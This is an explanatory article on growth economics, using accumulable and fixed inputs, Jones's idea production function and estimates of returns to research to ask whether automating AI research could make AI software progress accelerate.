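# Accumulable and fixed inputs as a way to draw the boundary of automated AI research

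## What do growth economists mean by accumulable and fixed inputs?

In growth economics, an accumulable input is one whose stock grows because earlier output or progress produces more of it, while a fixed input is one whose supply does not respond to either. Machines are the usual example of an accumulable input, since a richer economy can build more of them, and land is the usual example of a fixed one. Economists use the distinction to explain why growth sped up over most of history and has held roughly steady since the late nineteenth century. More recently, researchers have applied it to artificial intelligence, where AI systems now do part of the work of developing their successors. Better AI can then speed up the research that produces better AI, and the distinction offers a test of how far that self-improving process extends. An input to AI research is inside the process if better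 AI produces more of it, and outside otherwise.

### Production functions, stocks and flows

Growth theory starts from the production function, a rule that gives the output an economy gets from any amounts of its inputs. A common textbook version is

Y = S × K^(1/3) × L^(2/3)

Here Y is output per year, K is capital (machines, buildings, equipment), L is labour, and S is the level of technology, or the stock of useful ideas, which most papers write as A. If S is 1, eight workers with eight machines make 8 units a year, and the same workers with sixty-four machines make 16. Eight times as much capital only doubles output because there are fewer workers per machine.

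K, L and S are stocks, which are quantities measured at a given moment. Output is a flow, measured per year, and so is investment, the part of output that goes into new machines. Each year's new machines join the capital stock, less the ones that wear out, and next year's output depends on the new total. The rate at which a stock S changes, written dS/dt, is also a flow. Faster progress means a larger flow relative to the stock, so technology can rise every year while progress slows down.

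An elasticity measures how strongly one quantity responds to another. It is the percentage change in an output that follows a one per cent change in an input, with the other inputs held constant. For a power function the elasticity is the exponent, so in the equation above, one per cent more capital raises output by about a third of one per cent. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) builds a model of AI progress from elasticities, multiplying them along each chain of causes to find how strong the chain is.

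Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for Open Philanthropy, gives the definition that most of the AI literature follows, under which an input is accumulable if and only if more output leads to more of it. Erdil and Besiroglu (2023), in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation*, define it slightly more narrowly, as an input whose stock people can raise by reinvesting output. Capital is accumulable under both definitions and land under neither, since a country that doubles its income has no more land than before. Nobody reinvests output in people quite as a firm reinvests in machines, but if a bigger harvest means that more children survive, then output raises population and labour is accumulable in Davidson's sense.

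An input can grow and still be "fixed". If a population rises one per cent a year whatever happens to income, modellers call it exogenous, meaning that its growth is determined outside the economy. Whether an input is fixed also depends on the period considered. A firm's factory floor is fixed over a month but accumulable over ten years.

Accumulable inputs matter because they allow a feedback loop, in which more input produces more output, which in turn produces more input. Every growth model, including the old ones, has this loop for capital, but on its own it is too weak to sustain growth because of diminishing returns, as the example of the sixty-four machines showed. Technology strengthens the loop. Following the economist Paul Romer, Davidson points out that ideas are non-rival, meaning that one factory can use a design without leaving less of it for another. Doubling the factories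 and workers therefore doubles output without a second set of ideas, and doubling the ideas as well quadruples it. If capital, labour and technology are all accumulable, doubling them more than doubles output, and growth tends to speed up. A fixed input weakens this effect but doesn't necessarily cancel it. Suppose land has an exponent of 0.2 in the production function and capital and labour share the other 0.8. Doubling technology, capital and labour then still more than doubles output, multiplying it by about 3.5.

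How much a fixed input limits output depends on how easily other inputs can replace it. The elasticity of substitution, σ, measures this as the percentage by which firms raise the ratio of machines to workers when workers become 1 per cent more expensive relative to machines. At σ = 0.5, a 10 per cent rise in relative wages leads firms to use about 5 per cent more machines per worker. If one worker with one machine makes one unit of output, the standard formula with equal weights on the two inputs shows what happens when the number of machines rises to 100. Output rises to about 30 if σ is 2, to 10 if σ is 1, and to just under 2 if σ is 0.5, where it can never exceed 2 however many machines are added. Inputs with σ below 1 are complements, and the scarcer one limits output; inputs with σ above 1 are substitutes. Trammell and Korinek (2023), in *Economic Growth under Transformative AI*, put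 today's σ between capital and labour at no more than 1. Since capital accumulates with output and labour does not, labour is the input that limits output.

### How ideas produce ideas

So far technology has been a number that somebody supplies. Jones (1995), in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*, gave it a production function of its own, and nearly every model of AI research since has started from it:

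dS/dt = δ × L^λ × S^(1−β)

The flow of new ideas depends on research effort L (the number of researchers, say), the existing stock of ideas S, and a constant δ for researcher productivity. Dividing this flow by S gives the growth rate of technology, δ × L^λ × S^(−β), which is often easier to use.

The exponent λ is the parallelisation penalty. Economists also call it the stepping-on-toes effect, because researchers who work at the same time duplicate one another's work and have to coordinate. With λ at 0.5, it takes four times the researchers to double the flow of discoveries. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) uses a λ of 3/4, so doubling the researchers raises the flow by about 68 per cent.

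The exponent β measures diminishing returns to research, also called fishing out because researchers find the easy ideas first. At β = 1, doubling the level of technology halves the growth rate that the same researchers can produce. At β = 0, ideas get no harder to find. A negative β means each idea makes the next one easier to find, as a better microscope might.

In the long run, the ratio of the two, r = λ/β, matters most. It is called the returns to research. Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho (2024), in *Estimating Idea Production*, describe it as the growth rate of technology divided by the growth rate of research effort once both have settled into steady exponential growth. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) adds up Jones's equation over time and finds that S^β rises in proportion to the running total of L^λ. So when effort grows exponentially, each doubling of cumulative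 effort doubles technology r times. With λ = 0.6 and β = 0.4, r is 1.5, and technology rises about 2.8-fold for each doubling of cumulative effort.

Models built on Jones's equation are called semi-endogenous. In them, growth comes from research inside the economy, but when β is above zero, a constant number of researchers cannot sustain the growth rate. Steady growth requires research effort to grow steadily, and the growth rate is r times the rate at which effort grows. Jones concluded that the long-run growth rate depends only on factors economists usually take as given, such as population growth.

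### Three regimes

To find out what ideas can do unaided, hold research effort constant and choose units so that the constants drop out. What remains is dS/dt = S^(1−β). The growth rate is S^(−β), so everything turns on the sign of β. Starting from S = 1:

| β | Solution | S at t = 0.5 | S at t = 0.9 | S at t = 0.99 | S at t = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | 1/(1 − t) | 2 | 10 | 100 | none: S has passed every finite value before t = 1 |
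| 0 | e^t | 1.6 | 2.5 | 2.7 | 22,026 |
| 1 | 1 + t | 1.5 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 11 |

If β is below zero, the growth rate rises as technology improves, and technology reaches infinity at a finite date, which economists call an explosion. In a fizzle, where β is above zero, the growth rate keeps falling, although technology never stops improving. Growth is exponential for ever only if β is exactly zero. This knife-edge condition is awkward because rich countries have had roughly exponential growth for 150 years. Semi-endogenous models avoid the problem by assuming that research effort grows exponentially for reasons outside the model.

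In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) takes the prediction that S reaches infinity at a finite date as a sign that the model must stop fitting before then, much as an exponential fits only the early part of an S-curve. He also shows that the split into three cases is partly an artefact of using a power of S. If dS/dt equals S × log S, growth is doubly exponential, which is faster than any exponential, yet S stays finite at every date. So growth can explode in the wider sense, meaning that its rate keeps rising with no outside input growing, without S reaching infinity at a finite date.

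### Are ideas getting harder to find?

The sign of β is an empirical question, and the best-known evidence puts β well above zero. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compared the growth of technology with the number of researchers behind it in many industries, products and firms. Its main example is Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip. Keeping up that doubling now takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s.

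In the 2017 working paper version of the same study, Bloom, Jones and colleagues define research productivity as the growth rate of technology divided by the effective number of researchers. In the United States, research effort rose by a factor of 23 after the 1930s, while research productivity fell by a factor of 41. Research productivity halves about every 13 years, so the country has to double its research effort every 13 years to keep growing at the same pace.

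β is the yearly fall in research productivity divided by the yearly growth of technology. Chip density grew about 35 per cent a year while research productivity in chips fell about 7 per cent, so β is 7/35, or 0.2. For the whole economy, technology grew about 1.5 per cent a year and research productivity fell about 5 per cent, so β is more than 3. The working paper put the economy-wide figure at 3.4. Erdil and Besiroglu take returns of about 0.32 from the published version, which corresponds to a β of about 3.1 if λ is 1. Research productivity fell faster in chips than in the whole economy, even though chips have much milder diminishing returns, because chip firms added researchers so quickly.

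In the simplified equation from the last table, technology grows from 1 to only about 3 by t = 10 when β is 3.1 and effort is constant, compared with 22,026 on the exponential path.

These numbers assume λ = 1, but part of what looks like fishing out may be researchers duplicating one another's work. A λ of 3/4 lowers the economy-wide β from 3.1 to about 2.3 and leaves r unchanged, so r is the safer number to carry from one study to another. β also depends on the units of technology. Measuring technology by the square of chip density would double its growth rate and halve β, with no change in how hard research is. The β of 0.2 for transistors is therefore not directly comparable to the 3.1 for a whole economy's productivity, although the gap is too wide for units alone to explain. The choice of research input can even change the sign of the estimate, as in two versions of the cotton calculation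 that give 2.5 and −0.9. Erdil and colleagues add that often no available measure of research effort fits the record of progress significantly better than leaving effort out. A positive β is about as well supported as anything in this field, but the estimates are not reliable to two digits.

### When people were accumulable

If β is so far above zero, ideas alone cannot have produced accelerating growth, yet growth did accelerate over the long run. Davidson says it took thousands of years for annual growth in world output to rise from 0.03 to 0.3 per cent, and only a few hundred more to rise from 0.3 to 3 per cent. He attributes this acceleration to labour having once been accumulable. More ideas led to more food, which supported more people, who had more ideas.

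A little algebra shows what the loop does to Jones's equation. Suppose that technology one per cent better lets the land feed p per cent more people, and that a constant share of people come up with new ideas. Research effort then rises with S^p, and the equation becomes

dS/dt = δ × S^(1 + pλ − β)

Making the input accumulable adds pλ to the exponent, which has the same effect as subtracting pλ from β, although ideas are as hard to find as before. The economy now explodes if pλ is greater than β, whereas before β had to be negative. When p is 1, the exponent is 1 + λ − β, which Ord labels r. This differs from λ/β, but both pass 1 when λ passes β.

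Land, the fixed input, affects growth through p. If land has an exponent of one quarter in food production and population grows until people are back at subsistence, p is 4. If λ is 1, that would exceed even a β of 3.1. This comparison is weak evidence, since a β from the twentieth-century United States may have little to do with Neolithic farming. But the example shows that a fixed input can be part of the loop and slow it without stopping it.

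The link from output to population broke around 1880, when fertility in the developed countries began to fall while income per head kept rising, a change that demographers call the demographic transition. More output now made people richer and better educated but no longer more numerous. In the algebra, p drops to zero and the exponent falls back to 1 − β, so growth should stop accelerating. Output per head in the leading economies has in fact grown at a steady rate of about 2 per cent a year since 1900. Research effort kept rising, but for other reasons. Jones (2022), in *The Past and Future of Economic Growth*, attributes more than fifty years of American growth above its long-run rate to more schooling, a better allocation of resources and a rising share of effort going to research, none of which can rise indefinitely.

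Most papers on growth over the very long run instead describe a single jump around the industrial revolution, with no steady acceleration before or after it, as Davidson acknowledges. The ancient figures for output are too uncertain to settle the matter, and a model of the accelerating loop by his colleague David Roodman underpredicts growth around the industrial revolution. In reply, Davidson cites a 1993 study by Michael Kremer of five regions that were isolated from one another for millennia. Their ranking by technology in 1500 matches their ranking by population in 10,000 BCE, which would happen by chance once in 120 times. This is decent evidence that more people make more ideas. It is less direct evidence that more output leads to more people, and a comparison of five regions cannot show whether growth accelerated smoothly or jumped. Davidson concludes that the loop probably played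 an important part but does not fully explain the history, which seems about right. The account of the period after 1880 is better supported, because good data show both the fall in fertility and the steadiness of growth.

### Good's missing condition

The idea that machines could restart such a loop is older than Jones's equation. In 1965 the British statistician I. J. Good imagined a machine that far surpasses every human in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the machine could design better machines. Good concluded, in a passage that Ord reprints, that "there would then unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'". Such machines would make research labour an accumulable input, because progress could increase the supply of it, as progress once increased the number of farmers.

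Good's "unquestionably" is too strong. Suppose the first machine designs one that is 10 per cent better, that one designs a successor 5 per cent better than itself, the next gains 2.5 per cent, and so on. Every machine designs a better one, as Good supposed, but none is ever more than about 21 per cent better than the first. Good's premise guarantees that the stock of capability keeps rising, but an explosion depends on its growth rate. The extra research that each improvement supplies must outpace the extra difficulty of the next improvement, which in the algebra of the farmers means that pλ must exceed β. Ord also shows that if each generation of machines takes a fixed time to design and build the next, capability cannot reach infinity at a finite date, however large the gain per generation.

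Cunningham and colleagues make the same objection to Good and add that the explosion may also fail to follow if one input to the loop does not grow with the rest. When machine researchers are abundant but another input is scarce, the outcome depends on σ, as it did for the worker with a hundred machines.

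## How does the test sort the inputs to AI research?

Machine researchers can keep speeding up AI progress only if the other inputs they need also become more plentiful, or if they can manage without them. The test places such an input inside the boundary of AI research if better AI leads, directly or indirectly, to more of it, and outside otherwise. For example, chips pass the test if a better model earns more revenue and the company spends that money on chips, even if no AI system helped design or make them.

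Growth economists use the distinction between accumulable and fixed inputs to predict growth, but they don't say where AI research ends. Davidson uses it to explain ten thousand years of economic history. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, model an economy where research in one sector raises the productivity of research in others and higher output pays for further research. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill (2025), in *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, come closest to stating the test, in a footnote where they explain that a feedback loop arises only if people can convert extra output into extra input. Using the distinction to mark the edge of AI research is an inference from these models, but a natural one, because an input that AI progress cannot increase cannot pass on the effects of that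 progress.

The boundary could lie in several places. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill describe three feedback loops. In the software loop, AI systems improve algorithms, synthetic data and anything else that makes a given amount of compute go further. The chip technology loop covers the research and design work of firms such as Nvidia, which designs AI chips, and TSMC, which manufactures them. In the chip production loop, AI and robots also build the chips. An intelligence explosion might need only the software loop, the software and chip technology loops, or all three, and the boundary widens with each added loop.

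Defining "recursive self-improvement" has not settled the matter. In a note for METR, an organisation that evaluates the abilities of AI systems, two economists who co-wrote *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* explain that they avoid it as a technical term because people use it differently. Some apply it to any feedback from AI to better AI, while others reserve it for growth faster than exponential or for AI that improves without human help. The economists measure the strength of the feedback instead.

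### Loops as products of elasticities

Cunningham and colleagues draw each of their models as a graph. Its points are quantities such as software and AI capability, and an arrow with an elasticity runs from each input to whatever it helps produce. In their baseline model, human researchers and training compute are outside inputs, so arrows lead out of them but none lead in. The test is whether you can reach an input from AI capability by following the arrows.

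Write S for software, C for the capability of AI systems and dS/dt for the flow of software improvements. The baseline model has two loops. One runs directly from S to dS/dt, and in Jones's equation its strength is 1 − β. The other loop runs from S to C to dS/dt, since better software makes AI more capable and more capable AI does more of the research. The strength of a loop is the product of the elasticities along it, and the total is the sum over the loops:

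total = (1 − β) + (elasticity of C to S) × (elasticity of dS/dt to C)

If the total exceeds 1, the model has what Cunningham and colleagues call self-sustaining acceleration: software's growth rate rises as software improves, even with outside inputs held constant. The threshold is 1 because the growth rate rises only if dS/dt increases by a larger percentage than S.

Suppose, with illustrative numbers rather than estimates, that β is 0.6, so the direct loop has a strength of 0.4. Suppose also that 1 per cent better software makes AI 0.8 per cent more capable, and that 1 per cent more capable AI raises the flow of improvements by 0.5 per cent. The loop through capability then has a strength of 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.4, and the two loops together have a strength of 0.8. Each doubling of software lowers the growth rate by 13 per cent, so after ten doublings the growth rate is a quarter of what it was.

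If companies hand more of the research to AI and the last elasticity rises from 0.5 to 0.9, the loop through capability strengthens to 0.72 and the total rises to 1.12, even though ideas are as hard to find as before. Each doubling of software then raises the growth rate by about 9 per cent, so after ten doublings the rate is 2.3 times as high. Human researchers do not appear in the sum because their number is constant, but they still affect it, because how much a more capable AI adds to the flow of improvements depends on how well it can substitute for them.

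Adding up the loops in this way works only if software is the one stock that accumulates. If chips accumulate too, each stock affects the growth of the other. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues solved the general case. Put the elasticities in a grid, with a row for each flow and a column for each stock:

| | Effect of 1% more software | Effect of 1% more chips |
|---|---|---|
| Flow of software improvements | 0.8% | 0.5% |
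| Flow of new chips | 0.4% | 0.4% |

Neither stock can sustain an acceleration alone, because software's effect on its own flow is 0.8 and that of chips is 0.4, both below 1. But if software is 10 per cent better and chips are 5.8 per cent more plentiful, the flow of software improvements rises by 10.9 per cent and the flow of new chips by 6.3 per cent. Each flow has risen 1.09 times as much as its stock, so both growth rates go up. This multiple is the dominant eigenvalue of the grid, and growth accelerates when it exceeds 1. A model that kept chips outside the boundary would have shown growth slowing down.

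Whether a model predicts acceleration therefore depends on where the modeller draws the boundary, and Cunningham and colleagues draw it in different places. In the version they built to study bottlenecks, nothing in the model feeds into experiment compute, inference compute, training compute or data. When they add an economic feedback loop, output pays for more of all four, and only human researchers remain outside the loop. They assume that 1 per cent more output means 1 per cent more investment in each of the four, and note that "output" can mean the GDP of a country or the revenue of a single AI company.

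The boundary also divides AI's capabilities. In another version, Cunningham and colleagues separate narrow capabilities, which help improve algorithms, from broad ones, which raise economic output. Only narrow capabilities enter the sum for software, so software could accelerate without a matching acceleration in the economy. Broad capabilities would re-enter the loop if revenue paid for chips, because most customers pay for them.

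### Three senses of "fixed"

Some inputs are fixed because their supply never responds to AI progress. Human researchers are the usual example, since better AI does not produce more people. *Explosive Growth from AI*, a review by Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, likewise treats today's stock of labour as not accumulable. However, the total staff of the leading AI companies grew two- to threefold a year between 2023 and 2025, according to estimates that Cunningham and colleagues collect. AI progress brought these companies money from investors and customers, which they used to hire people away from other work. Human researchers can therefore pass the test for one company, but they nearly fail it for the world as a whole, because hiring and training can raise the share of people who do AI research only so far.

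Other inputs respond to AI progress, but too slowly for the period considered. The main example is chips over a few months. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, note that a company can use an improved AI system for research almost immediately, while better hardware usually requires years of manufacturing and construction. The world's AI computing capacity still grows by a factor of about 3.3 a year, or roughly 35 per cent in three months, but that growth comes largely from factories and orders that predate those three months. It would have happened without the latest AI progress, so it is exogenous over the period.

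A modeller can also hold an input constant by assumption. Ord writes AI labour as compute multiplied by software efficiency and holds compute constant, arguing that it will grow much more slowly than software in a self-reinforcing loop. The assumption doesn't describe the present very well. On the estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use, software efficiency triples every year, about as fast as computing capacity grows. Constant compute is a fair approximation only once software improves much faster than compute grows.

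Assumptions of this kind can be much further from the truth. Davidson found that most of the papers he reviewed that project world output to 2100 treat technology as exogenous, usually growing at a constant rate, although research depends on the economy that funds it. He describes a trade-off in which a model that explains more of its inputs is more ambitious, but critics can dispute more of it.

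These senses are easy to confuse because they all appear as constants in an equation. A finding that software progress fizzles out when chips are fixed for six months can't be applied to a decade.

### From months to years

An input that is fixed over a short period can be accumulable over a longer one. Over a few weeks, an AI company's stock of chips is fixed. The company can still move chips from one use to another, and OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding inference had grown a hundredfold in six months. This source of growth runs out because a share cannot exceed 100 per cent. Over a year, the company can use its revenue to rent or buy more chips, though if chip factories are already at capacity, it mostly takes them from other buyers. Over several years, chip manufacturers can build new factories in response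 to the demand, in which case better AI has increased the world's supply of chips.

The length of the relevant period depends on how fast software improves. Suppose a chip factory takes three years to build. If software efficiency keeps tripling every year, as it does today, it grows 27-fold in that time, and the new chips arrive early enough to contribute to much of the later progress. If software improved ten times as fast, the same 27-fold gain would take less than four months, and a factory begun at the start would not yet have made any chips. Faster software progress therefore moves chips outside the boundary for as long as the acceleration lasts, unless AI also shortens construction.

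The table sorts the main inputs on this basis. "Months" means less than a year, and "years" means long enough to design a chip and build a factory to make it.

| Input | What makes it grow | Over months | Over years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human researchers | Population, schooling, hiring from other work | Outside | Outside for the world; partly inside for one company |
| AI researchers | Better software, more inference compute | Inside | Inside |
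| Inference compute | More chips, or chips moved from other uses | Outside, apart from reallocation | Inside |
| Experiment compute | More chips, or chips moved from other uses | Outside, apart from reallocation | Inside |
| Training compute | More chips, or chips moved from other uses | Outside, apart from reallocation | Inside |
| Data | Human writing and expert work; examples that AI systems generate and check | Mixed | Mixed |
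| Chip quality | Research and design at chip firms | Outside | Inside |
| Chip output | Factories, workers, robots | Outside | Inside |
| Energy | Power stations and grids | Outside | Inside, where permits and fuel allow |
| Land | Nothing | Outside | Outside |

Over months, at least, AI researchers are an accumulable input, while the inference compute they run on is fixed. The number of AI researchers depends on chips and software, and as Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* explains, better algorithms let a company run more of them on the same chips. Chan and colleagues estimate that if AI systems reached expert level in AI research and cost no more to run than today's systems, one leading developer's compute could support the equivalent of at least millions of top human researchers. If research were fully automated, even the current pace of efficiency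 gains would expand that workforce a hundredfold within months or years, whereas the number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

Data has a mixed status in the table because its supply depends on the domain. In mathematics and programming, a model can generate its own attempts and learn from whether they succeed, whereas in biology it may need slow and costly feedback from the physical world.

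The entries for chips over years rest on two causal chains. Better AI can design better chips, since design is intellectual work. Making more chips takes physical labour, so AI can do that by itself only with robots that build the factories. Until then, better AI increases chip output mostly through revenue, which still passes the test.

Energy and land are neither clearly accumulable nor clearly fixed. Cunningham and colleagues cite a report that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026, so companies cannot always buy the power and sites they need. Nobody can make more land, but a company can put more compute on each hectare. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill similarly argue that innovation has more than made up for past scarcities of raw materials, and they expect this to continue until people have used up the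 materials of the Earth or the solar system.

### What a fixed input does to the loop

An input can be outside the boundary without preventing progress from accelerating. In Ord's equation for AI labour, compute appears only as a constant multiplier. If λ is 0.6, a company with twice the chips makes progress about 50 per cent faster at any given level of software. But whether progress accelerates depends only on whether λ exceeds β.

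The outcome changes if research needs the fixed input as a separate input that must be combined with AI labour. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) treat cognitive labour and research compute as separate inputs and ask whether they are complements, but their estimates are inconclusive.

Suppose research effort combines AI labour, which grows in step with software, and a fixed quantity of experiment compute, with equal weights and with λ at 0.6. At the start, 1 per cent more AI labour raises research effort by half a per cent. The loop through AI labour then has a strength of 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the total is 1.1 if β is 0.2, or 0.9 if β is 0.4. After AI labour has grown tenfold, the totals depend on the elasticity of substitution, σ:

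| σ | Rise in research effort from 1% more AI labour | Total if β = 0.2 | Total if β = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.09% | 0.85 | 0.65 |
| 1 | 0.50% | 1.10 | 0.90 |
| 2 | 0.76% | 1.26 | 1.06 |

When σ is 1, the fixed input halves the strength of the loop but doesn't weaken it further, so whether progress accelerates depends on diminishing returns. When σ is 0.5 and β is 0.2, software progress accelerates only until AI labour has doubled. After that, the shortage of compute outweighs the extra labour and the growth rate falls, although software keeps improving. When σ is 2 and β is 0.4, progress slows at first, then accelerates once AI labour has grown fourfold, because by then the fixed compute hardly matters.

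A total above 1 today therefore doesn't guarantee a total above 1 later. Cunningham and colleagues call a temporary acceleration a growth spurt, and they show that one can occur even if every input in the table is plentiful, because AI may be unable to improve part of the software. Suppose training a model requires two processes that each use half the compute, and AI can improve only one of them. If AI cuts the compute for that process by a factor of 100, the total falls from 100 units to 50.5. Overall efficiency has not quite doubled, and further work on the same process can add almost nothing.

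## Is AI cognitive labour enough by itself?

The narrowest boundary for the self-improving process contains only software and the AI researchers that run on it. The numbers of chips and people stay fixed, and AI systems can do every research task that people do. If extra thinking can also make up for a shortage of chips, research effort depends on cognitive labour alone. This assumption is generous, so it gives the best case for AI labour. In this case, software speeds up its own progress if r, the returns to research, is above 1. Most central estimates of r for AI software lie between 1 and 2, but their margins of error often extend below 1.

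### From software to researchers and back

In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu start from the number of AI researchers that a company can run. Let K be its inference compute and c the compute that one AI researcher needs when software stands at S = 1. Software that is twice as good halves the compute per researcher, so the number of AI researchers is S × K/c. A company with a million chips that needs ten chips per researcher can run 100,000 of them at S = 1 and 200,000 at S = 2. If each one is a perfect substitute for a human researcher, and the company also employs H people, then total research labour is H + S × K/c. In Jones's equation this gives

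dS/dt = δ × (H + S × K/c)^λ × S^(1−β)

Once the AI researchers far outnumber the people, H hardly matters and can be dropped. Collecting the powers of S leaves

dS/dt = δ × (K/c)^λ × S^(1+λ−β)

Dividing by S gives the growth rate, a constant times S^(λ−β). This is the farmers' equation again with p equal to 1, because 1 per cent better software supports 1 per cent more researchers. Growth therefore explodes if λ is larger than β, that is, if r exceeds 1.

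Some papers write φ for 1 − β and state the condition λ/β > 1 as φ + λ > 1. This form also works when β is zero or negative, where the ratio loses its meaning. Whitfill and Wu show that the condition is enough only if labour and research compute are substitutes.

The same algebra gives the share of research labour that AI must supply for growth to accelerate. If that share is *a*, a 1 per cent improvement in software adds only *a* per cent to total research labour, so growth accelerates only when *a* × λ exceeds β, that is, when *a* exceeds 1/r. AI must therefore supply more than 83 per cent of the labour if r is 1.2, and more than two thirds if r is 1.5. If r is below 1, even complete automation is not enough.

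### What r leaves open

Suppose software efficiency starts out tripling every year, a growth rate of ln 3, or about 1.1, and λ is 0.6. If r is 1.2, β is 0.5 and the growth rate rises with S^0.1, so each doubling of software takes about 7 per cent less time than the one before. S^(−0.1) starts at 1 and falls in a straight line by 0.11 a year. It reaches zero after about nine years, when S becomes infinite and the model breaks down. If r is 0.8, β is 0.75 and each doubling takes about 11 per cent longer than the last.

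| Years from start | Software if r = 1.2 | Software if r = 1 | Software if r = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.2 | 3 | 2.8 |
| 3 | 55 | 27 | 15 |
| 5 | 2,900 | 243 | 55 |
| 7 | 2.3 million | 2,187 | 166 |

After one year the three paths are almost indistinguishable, given how rough measurements of software efficiency are, but by the seventh year they differ widely.

The ratio r determines whether growth accelerates, but the speed of the acceleration depends on λ − β. With λ at 0.3 and β at 0.25, r is still 1.2, yet the model reaches infinity in 18 years instead of nine.

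Timing also depends on how much faster research becomes when it is automated, because the table assumes that today's pace continues. Chan and colleagues expect one developer to run millions of AI researchers, based on a short calculation. OpenAI alone can generate about 10 trillion tokens (the word fragments that language models produce) each day. On a benchmark of AI research tasks, models produced about 500,000 tokens in runs of up to eight hours, so the company could run the equivalent of about 20 million researchers. Allowing for a tenfold error either way gives a range of 2 million to 200 million, whereas the leading companies employ thousands.

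Suppose automation multiplied effective research labour by only 100. With λ at 0.6, the flow of discoveries would immediately rise 16-fold, and the path with r at 1.2 would reach infinity in about seven months. The path with r at 0.8 would raise software efficiency about 5,200-fold in the first year, which is nearly eight years of progress at today's pace, even though progress would slow throughout. So a very fast year is possible even when r is below 1 and a lasting acceleration is not. Both figures ignore the need for experiment compute. If that compute is hard to replace, the initial jump would be considerably smaller.

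### Estimates of r for software

The simplest estimate of r is the growth rate of software divided by that of research effort. It needs very little data, but Erdil and colleagues recommend it only for rough calculations. With more data, a statistician can add random shocks to Jones's equation and find the λ and β that fit best. Where data are scarce, they can instead start from a prior range for each and update it with the data available.

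Most of the recent debate relies on estimates from Ho and Whitfill (2025), *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*. They used historical data on three subfields of AI research and measured research effort by the number of different authors publishing in each. Their central estimates of r range from 1.2 to 1.9. The 90 per cent ranges, which Chan and colleagues report, are 0.7 to 2.1, 0.4 to 2.7 and 1.1 to 3.2. Only one of the three lies entirely above 1, so the data favour an acceleration but do not establish one. Ho and Whitfill also made a calculation for AI companies. According to the Effective Altruism Forum's automatically generated summary of their post, software there grows about 1.3 times as fast as research labour, but treating compute as a separate input cuts the returns roughly threefold, to below 1.

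In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson conclude that feedback loops could overcome diminishing returns once AI automates AI research. Cunningham and colleagues cite this work, along with the survey by Erdil and colleagues, for the finding that software progress would not accelerate if research labour were constant. These conclusions are consistent because β for software is positive, meaning that ideas get harder to find, so any acceleration must come from growth in the number of AI researchers. Whitfill and Wu read the survey as imperfect evidence, varying by domain, that this growth could be large enough. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues likewise place the automation of software research alone at about the threshold.

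The newest estimate, from September 2026, is a back-of-the-envelope figure of 1. Cunningham and colleagues take algorithmic efficiency and research effort to both triple each year, so the ratio of their growth rates is ln 3/ln 3. For research effort, they would ideally average the growth of human researchers, experiment compute and inference compute, weighted by what companies spend on each, but companies don't publish those shares. The weights hardly matter if spending on inference for research is small, because staff and experiment compute both seem to grow about threefold a year. That spending was probably small in 2024, when the efficiency estimate was made, but this is a much less safe assumption now that companies run coding agents on a large scale.

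The numerator is no more certain. Cunningham and colleagues list several estimates of how fast algorithmic efficiency improves. The table's right-hand column shows the r each would imply if research effort tripled every year. Pretraining is the main stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

| Yearly gain in efficiency | What the estimate covers | Implied r |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining of small models | 0.4 |
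| 2.5 times | Pretraining at the largest scale | 0.8 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.0 |
| 3.5 times | The whole process of development | 1.1 |
| 10 times | The whole process of development | 2.1 |

The tenfold figure comes from Anson Ho in 2026. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, he argues that some earlier analyses used too slow a rate of software progress, and that correcting this makes an explosion look more likely. He adds that they also left out innovations that help mainly when training compute is large. Including those makes an explosion look less likely.

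The r of 1 from Cunningham and colleagues includes every research input, but the software-only loop increases only labour. Chan and colleagues point out that r is lower when only labour increases, so an all-input r of 1 implies a value below 1 for this loop, unless labour can substitute for compute.

### Why r is hard to measure

Computer chess shows the difficulties well because its data are unusually good. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has a record of improvements from 2013 to 2024. Erdil and colleagues convert its rating gains into software efficiency by comparing them with the gains from running the program on faster hardware, and count 100 rating points as a doubling of efficiency. The output can therefore be measured, but it is unclear whose work to count as the input. It could be the handful of people who work on the best chess programs, or everyone in the world who works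 on game-playing programs. When a field is young, the narrow count can grow much faster than the broad one, and faster input growth means a lower r. Stockfish's efficiency also jumped in 2020, when its developers added neural networks, a technique developed mostly by people outside chess.

Counting the authors of AI papers raises the same problem. If the count leaves out an adjacent field whose research workforce grows at a different rate, the estimate of r can be too high or too low. Companies also keep much of their research private, so the number of published authors may be a poor measure of the effort behind the leading models.

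Software progress is even harder to measure in AI than in chess. Analysts usually estimate how much capability the growth in training compute would produce and attribute the rest to software. But software and compute grew together, and some innovations work well only at scale. The transformer, the design behind today's language models, brings large gains when training compute is high and small ones when it is low. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate the problem with an extreme case in which better software raises capability only until efficiency matches the amount of compute. If compute stays at 100 units, software improvements add nothing once efficiency reaches 100. An analyst looking back on years of growing compute would have recorded steady software progress and a high r, with no warning that both depended on the growth in compute.

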